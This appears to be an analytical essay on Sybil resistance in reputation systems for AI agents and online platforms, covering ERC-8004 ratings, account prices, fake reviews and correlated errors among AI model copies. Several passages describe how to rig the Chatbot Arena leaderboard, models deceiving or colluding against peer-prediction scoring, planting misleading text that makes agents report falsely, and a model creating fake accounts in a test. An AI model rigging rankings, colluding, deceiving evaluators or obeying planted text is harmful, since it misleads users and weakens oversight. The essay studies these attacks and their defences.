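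The few ratings that cite a payment give some reason to doubt the flags. Base had 770 such ratings, and 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a reason not to trust the payment field, which anyone can fill in. But they also matched 669 of the cited payments to real transactions, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account. So at least roughly 600 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. The reviewers may have been paying themselves, which costs only the marketplace's fees, or they may have been genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder for an innocent reason.

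Blockchain records also can't show whether people, simple scripts or AI models ran the wallets. Models can create fake accounts, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that one had done so during a test.

### The standard's own defence

*ERC-8004* warns that a summary of everyone's ratings is open to Sybil attacks, and its designers never meant the raw average to be a trust score. In the deployed version, the summary function won't run unless the reader lists the reviewers whose ratings it should count. The designers see their contribution as public data in a common format, and they expect others to build reputation systems for the reviewers. CryptoSlate compares the result to a shared event rail on which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can build their own trust models.

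This is a reasonable division of labour. Email standards likewise leave spam filtering to mail providers. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes an explorer that already counts only values from 0 to 100 under recognised tags and penalises feedback from wallets with little history. However, Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer reputation systems the designers were relying on didn't yet exist.

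Wallet history is also cheap to fake. Fifty transactions cost about 14 cents at the price of a rating on Base, and an attacker can open wallets months before it needs them. A list of trusted reviewers would be harder to get onto, but trust would again have to start from known parties, and a newcomer who knows no reviewers would have no list to supply.

Filtering can't replace missing honest ratings either. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined 34,338 Ethereum agents up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% had no clients on record. Of the 1,652 that had any, 89% had exactly one. If a reader's filter removes that client, the agent has no score.

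In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this could matter a lot on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording feedback. The registry has too few ratings to support a score, but agents may still have trustworthy partners whose dealings with them were never recorded.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal, using either a shared funding source or an attested identity to group wallets that belong together. They also propose requiring proof of a real transaction and making a score more expensive to change when more money depends on it. They don't conclude that every reviewer needs a certified identity. Nobody has yet tested the proposed changes together against attackers who adapt to them.

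### Many accounts with one owner

It is easier to count accounts per owner than to detect an attack. Reid and colleagues report nearly ninety Moltbook agents for each known owner, but that ratio doesn't show that any owner's agents voted together. The true number of agents per person could be higher if some people had several owner accounts, or lower if the researchers couldn't find every owner.

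Ownership of ERC-8004 agents looks similarly concentrated. The top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BSC. One reason is that platforms register agents for customers. On Base, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Each address could belong to a separate customer, or one person could control them all with a script.

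Ratings from a single prolific reviewer are easier to filter out than ratings spread across many fake identities. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, studied the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum and found that only 628 had received feedback. One client had written 65.82% of it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which describes the data they used, reports 980 ratings from 197 addresses, so this client wrote about 645. Such a client can distort an unfiltered average, but anyone can remove all 645 ratings by excluding one address. If the same client had used 645 wallets, the ratings would have appeared to come from 645 different reviewers.

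### The price of a phone-verified account

Many websites require more than a free wallet and text a code to each new user's phone. This creates a market for phone numbers that can receive the codes. Researchers track prices in this market with the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, 2025).

University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025:

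| By country | Price | By platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

Unlike an entry fee, a phone check costs most honest clients nothing, because they already have a number, but it still charges the attacker. On the plumber site, though, each of the rival's four fakes earned about $1.11 from the site's own payments. At the British price, the fakes would make a profit even before counting the damage to the plumber. At the Japanese price, the check would deter an attack worth up to about $15.

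The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. This suggests that strict rules for phone companies can make fake accounts much more expensive, although countries also differ in other ways. A platform benefits only if it requires local numbers, because an attacker can otherwise buy the cheapest foreign ones. On Facebook, for instance, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing where it was registered.

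WhatsApp and Telegram users can see the country code of an account's phone number, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and account prices for Facebook or Instagram. This fits higher demand from political influence campaigns, but prices alone can't show who bought the accounts.

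Listed prices can understate the real cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. The index measures the price of registering an account, which the platform may later detect and remove. Even so, these prices support Adler and colleagues' doubts about relying on phone numbers.

### Rigging an AI leaderboard

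Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It calculates a score for each model from all the votes, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that models are easy to recognise from their answers, which undermines the anonymity meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. They collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier identified a given model more than 95% of the time.

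They then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. An attacker needed 696 votes to move one of Google's Gemini models from second place to first, and 381 to move the lowest-ranked model they examined up four places. The attacker has to keep entering prompts until the right model comes up, so the Gemini attack took about 45,000 prompts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of that waiting. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For example, an attacker can vote against the model one place above the target whenever it appears. In the paper's simulations, this strategy could improve a model's rank with hundreds of rigged votes, and in one case raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places. But the attacker has to recognise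 every model on the site, not just the target.

Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site without defences costs about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Their formula for the total cost adds the price of the accounts and of each action. If the site required a phone number and allowed 100 prompts per account, the Gemini attack would need 450 accounts, which would cost $117 at the average American price in the Cambridge index.

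If the site instead ignored votes on previously used prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for the whole attack. In this example, raising the cost of each vote protects the ranking far better than slightly raising the cost of each account. But a company promoting its own model could avoid much of this cost by logging the model's answers or adding a hidden watermark to them.

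The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, the site worked with them on further defences, including logins and tests to tell humans from bots. The researchers also tried a statistical check for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but missed those who followed the published ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed these attackers too, but made the leaderboard less accurate.

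Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before the site lists a model. This prevents a few votes from deciding a new model's rank, as can happen with an ERC-8004 agent, but it doesn't remove rigged votes.

Both teams ran their attacks offline to avoid contaminating the real rankings. When Huang and colleagues published their paper, the site's operators knew of no actual attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though a successful attacker would have tried to avoid being noticed. The two studies therefore show that rigging was feasible, but not that anyone had done it.

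### Requiring a purchase

Hotel reviews offer older evidence of real manipulation. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers who had booked through the site could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. They reasoned that an independent hotel with a small owner gains more from fake reviews than a branded hotel whose owner has many hotels. If fake reviews were easier to post on TripAdvisor, the two sites' reviews should differ most around independent hotels.

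Independent hotels with small owners had more very positive reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels did. Hotels near them had more very negative reviews, so their neighbours may have posted fake reviews to hurt them.

Comparing the same hotel on two sites removes most of the effect of its actual quality. The two sites may attract different guests, but this would explain the results only if the difference depended on who owned the hotel and who owned the one next door. The comparison doesn't show which reviews are fake, and nobody assigned the posting rules at random. The study is still good evidence that requiring a purchase reduces fake reviews, even without a separate identity check.

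Sellers can get around a purchase requirement by refunding reviewers. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund. Ratings and sales rose for a while. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased. The timing suggests that the fake reviews had helped sell products that later customers disliked.

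A purchase requirement is therefore a better defence against sabotage than against self-promotion. A hotel that books its own room loses only the booking site's commission, while a hotel posting a bad review of a competitor has to pay the competitor first. The same would be true if ERC-8004 accepted ratings only from clients who had paid the agent. But the median x402 payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so even sabotage would be cheap unless a rating's weight depended on how much the client had spent.

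## Whether copies of one model count as separate witnesses

Certification lets a site count owners rather than accounts. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, argues that the site should count evidence instead, because honest reporters with different owners can all repeat a single observation.

Peer prediction assumes that reports are correlated only because the reporters observed the same thing. Two clients of a plumber, for example, agree because they both saw how good or bad his work was. Reports from agents that run the same model are also correlated because the agents share that model. If it misreads a photograph, they can all submit the same wrong report, even if every owner is honest and properly certified.

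### Ten copies with one error

Suppose a plumber fits a new type of valve in ten homes, and each client asks an AI agent to judge from photographs whether it is safe. The valve is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each agent is right 80% of the time. Ten copies of one model either all recognise the problem or all miss it:

| | Ten independent agents | Ten copies with one common error |
|---|---|---|
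| A given agent is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 96.7% | 80% |
| The majority is wrong | 0.6% | 20% |
| All ten give the same wrong answer | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

Someone who assumes that ten matching reports are independent will put the chance of a mistake at about one in a million, when it is actually one in five because the reports come from copies of one model.

Copies also earn more than independent agents. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh multi-task rule, two copies score 0.50, the same as two fakes that share an arbitrary answer, while independent agents score 0.18. If everyone else runs the popular but flawed model, an agent that is always right scores only 0.30, so its owner would earn more by switching to that model.

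An attacker can exploit a flaw shared by copies of a model without creating any accounts. Suppose the plumber's rival finds a way to make one popular model report "bad" every time, perhaps by planting misleading text on a page that clients' agents read. On the site with ten honest clients, Alice has a reason to lie about good work if three other clients use that model, even though each of them is a real person with one account.

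### How many independent reporters a crowd is worth

Most groups of agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two reporters' errors. If n reports are equally noisy, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one report. An average of m independent reports has 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

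m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reports are equivalent to ten independent reports if the correlation ρ between them is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. As the number of reports n grows, the equivalent number of independent reports m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million reports are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. It is exact for averages when errors are equally correlated, but it doesn't fully determine how often a majority vote will be wrong. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that votes still have a similar limit, because shared errors leave a minimum error rate that additional voters can't remove.

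### Measured correlations between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

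Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, because the best models failed on the same hard questions.

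People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to these questions are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is still about twice what the nine models' answers are worth.

A larger panel hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar questions and again got about two effective votes. Their separate measure of how varied the models' departures from human opinion are gives between 4.2 and 6.5. On panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less redundant ones improved both this variety and the panel's accuracy, so an operator can gain something by choosing models that differ.

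Copies of one model are much closer to the worst case. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates of hard-to-guess quantities from 15 models. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Each model tended to make the same mistake whenever it was given the same question, even though its copies weren't influencing each other. The data don't show how much of this comes from shared training text and how much from peculiarities of the questions, though suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of it.

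Those models were fairly small, but a stronger one shows the same problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), models read the record of a card game and had to work out which of two hinting conventions each player was using. Where the record contained evidence about a player, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%. But when one copy of Opus was wrong, three others were wrong too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Three copies of Opus all failed 9% of the time, not far below GPT-5.4-mini's 16%. If Opus's errors had been independent, that figure would have been 0.15%. Opus made fewer mistakes than the weaker model, but a second copy was less likely to catch them.

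The table gives the effective numbers from these studies and from Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, in which three models used identical search results to settle 1,189 past questions. The range for Kota comes from applying the formula to the lowest and highest correlations. The card-game figure uses a different definition, the number of independent observers who would all be wrong together as rarely as the group tested. The tasks differ too, so small differences between rows mean little.

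| Reporters | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | – | 2.0–2.2 |
| 3 models with the same search results (Kota) | 0.53–0.69 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 3 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 (*Smart Alone, Blind Together*) | – | 1.1 |

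Agreement between different models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kota's test, all three models gave the same answer with high confidence on nearly half of the questions, and those answers were right 98% of the time. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

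Agents lose more independence if they read each other's answers before giving their own, as a public registry allows. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was also less accurate than a confidence-weighted vote in Kota's test, at about 76% versus 83%, because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

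### Language models as each other's peers

One experiment in which models assessed one another worked well, although the results above seem to count against the practice. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write 420 questions, answer all of them and grade each other's answers, which produced 55,440 peer judgments. To check whether such grades track the truth, they repeated the grading on two standard tests with known answers. The models' average peer grades had a correlation with their accuracy of 0.90 on a test of common misconceptions and 0.87 on school mathematics. On the misconceptions test, the correlation between the models' grades for their own answers and their accuracy was only 0.54.

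The judges' grades had an average pairwise correlation of 0.61. This figure can't be used in the formula for effective sample size, because judges also agree when an answer really is good. The result doesn't contradict the studies of shared errors. A ranking averages hundreds of questions, so a mistake that all the judges make on one question does little harm unless similar mistakes keep favouring the same model.

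Copies of one model could bias peer grading. Margalit and colleagues leave out each model's grades for itself, but a copy under another name would still count as a peer. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

None of the twelve models had anything to gain from lying. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, deal with models that might deceive, and extend peer prediction from short answers to whole written arguments. A small language model, which they call the expert, calculates how likely one participant's answer is. It then reads another participant's answer to the same question and calculates the probability again. The participant whose answer the expert has just read scores

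log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

An answer scores well if it makes the other participants' answers easier to predict. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, and the expert doesn't need to be able to work it out.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

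Peer prediction also worked when they used it to evaluate models, even with participants more than 100 times larger than the expert. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Their explanation for peer prediction's success is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it has just read, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

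Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large enough pool. But these results protect only against a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion.

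In their appendix, they ran four copies of one model and told one, two or three of them to mislead. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deception scored better when two of the four deceived. With a much weaker expert of 360 million parameters, honesty still generally scored better when two copies deceived, and results were mixed with three. A deceiver that switched to honesty while the others kept deceiving would usually have gained, but a principal with several copies cares about their total score. It could also tune the copies' answers to predict each other, which they didn't test.

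Honest mistakes are a separate problem. The participants in the training experiment were also copies of one model, and a mistake they all made would help the expert predict the other answers as well as the truth would. Qiu and colleagues checked that the method wasn't simply rewarding similarity. It still picked out deceptive answers when the participants came from different model families, or when half of them were deceptive, but these checks concerned deliberate deception. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could produce that pattern, although the study didn't test for them.

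In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a language model a simpler question, whether two reports describe the same source, and score agents by how reliably its answers are correct. An agent that only alters what it observed can't increase the information its report shares with others, so it gains nothing by distorting its report. They acknowledge that this can fail if agents add shared but unhelpful content. Copies could easily do so, for instance by all inserting the same irrelevant detail from the document they are summarising.

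### Copies that have seen different things

The best argument for counting copies as separate witnesses is that independent evidence matters more than an independent way of thinking. A company's forty agents may all run the same model, yet each may have had a different experience with a web service.

Bara's experiment supports this reply. A small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. Bara then combined its estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time:

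| Reports | Memos they came from | How often the range contained the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 1 | 40% |
| 32 | 1 | 26% |
| 16 | 16 | 93% |

Sixteen copies of the same model behaved almost like sixteen independent reporters when each had a different memo. When all sixteen had the same memo, they produced far too much confidence. Rereading a memo corrected few mistakes, because the model's errors on repeated readings had a correlation of 0.72.

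However, the task is a favourable case for the reply, because the model had to combine a few figures and its errors on one memo had little to do with its errors on the next. In the valve case, by contrast, ten clients can each send a genuine photograph of a different installation, and a model that doesn't recognise the fault will miss it in all of them. Copies with separate evidence count as separate witnesses when they record what happened, such as whether a service responded or how long it took. Separate evidence helps much less when the model has to judge whether the result was good.

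### Counting identities, principals or information

An operator can therefore count forty reports on a web service in three ways, and the results can be very different. The correlations in this table are illustrative:

| Where the reports come from | Identities | Principals | Independent reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's 40 agents, each after using the service | 40 | 1 | 13.6, if errors have a correlation of 0.05 |
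| 40 customers' agents on one model, all reading the same status page | 40 | 40 | 1.1, if errors have a correlation of 0.9 |
| One company's 40 fakes that never used the service | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Counting principals gives too little weight to the company's real experience and far too much to the forty customers. But the figure of 13.6 assumes that the company's agents report honestly. If the company tells all forty agents what to say, their reports show only what the company wants others to believe.

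An attacker can inflate a count of identities by opening more accounts, since the count requires only a list of accounts. Counting principals instead requires certified credentials, but an attacker can rent these or borrow them from accomplices.

To count independent information, the operator needs far more data, including what each agent observed and which model it runs. The operator also needs past questions with known answers to measure how errors are correlated, but peer-based measurement is meant to work without known answers.

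The reports alone can't show whether their sources are independent. Suppose two reporters are each right 70% of the time and agree. Their answer is 70% likely to be right if one copied the other, but 84.5% likely if they worked independently. The reports look identical in both cases, so Bara proves that no rule based on the reports alone can give the correct probability in both. Comparing the wording doesn't solve this either. In groups of four reports, a change of writing style raised a text-matching program's estimate of the number of sources by 1.4, while raising the true number from one to four moved the estimate by only 0.04. An attacker could therefore make one source look like several by rewording its reports.

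The operator could ask agents to declare their models and sources, but if independent reports carry more weight, owners have a reason to lie. The operator can check some of these claims. A payment record can show that an agent used a service, and the simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena showed that a model's answers often reveal which model it is. An attacker might have a second model rewrite the first one's reports to hide its identity. Bara does not solve the problem of getting truthful declarations.

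Fakes can also manipulate known-answer questions. They can deliberately vary their answers on the questions the operator uses to measure correlation, then act together on the question that matters.

A site that discounts similar reporters also gives attackers a new way to reduce an honest reporter's influence. Suppose nine fake accounts copy Alice's published reviews for a year. The site counts the ten accounts as one reporter and gives each a tenth of a vote. When the fakes then attack a plumber she has praised, they hold nine-tenths of her former influence. If the site's operators know that the nine fakes have one owner and merge them before measuring similarity, Alice keeps half her vote.
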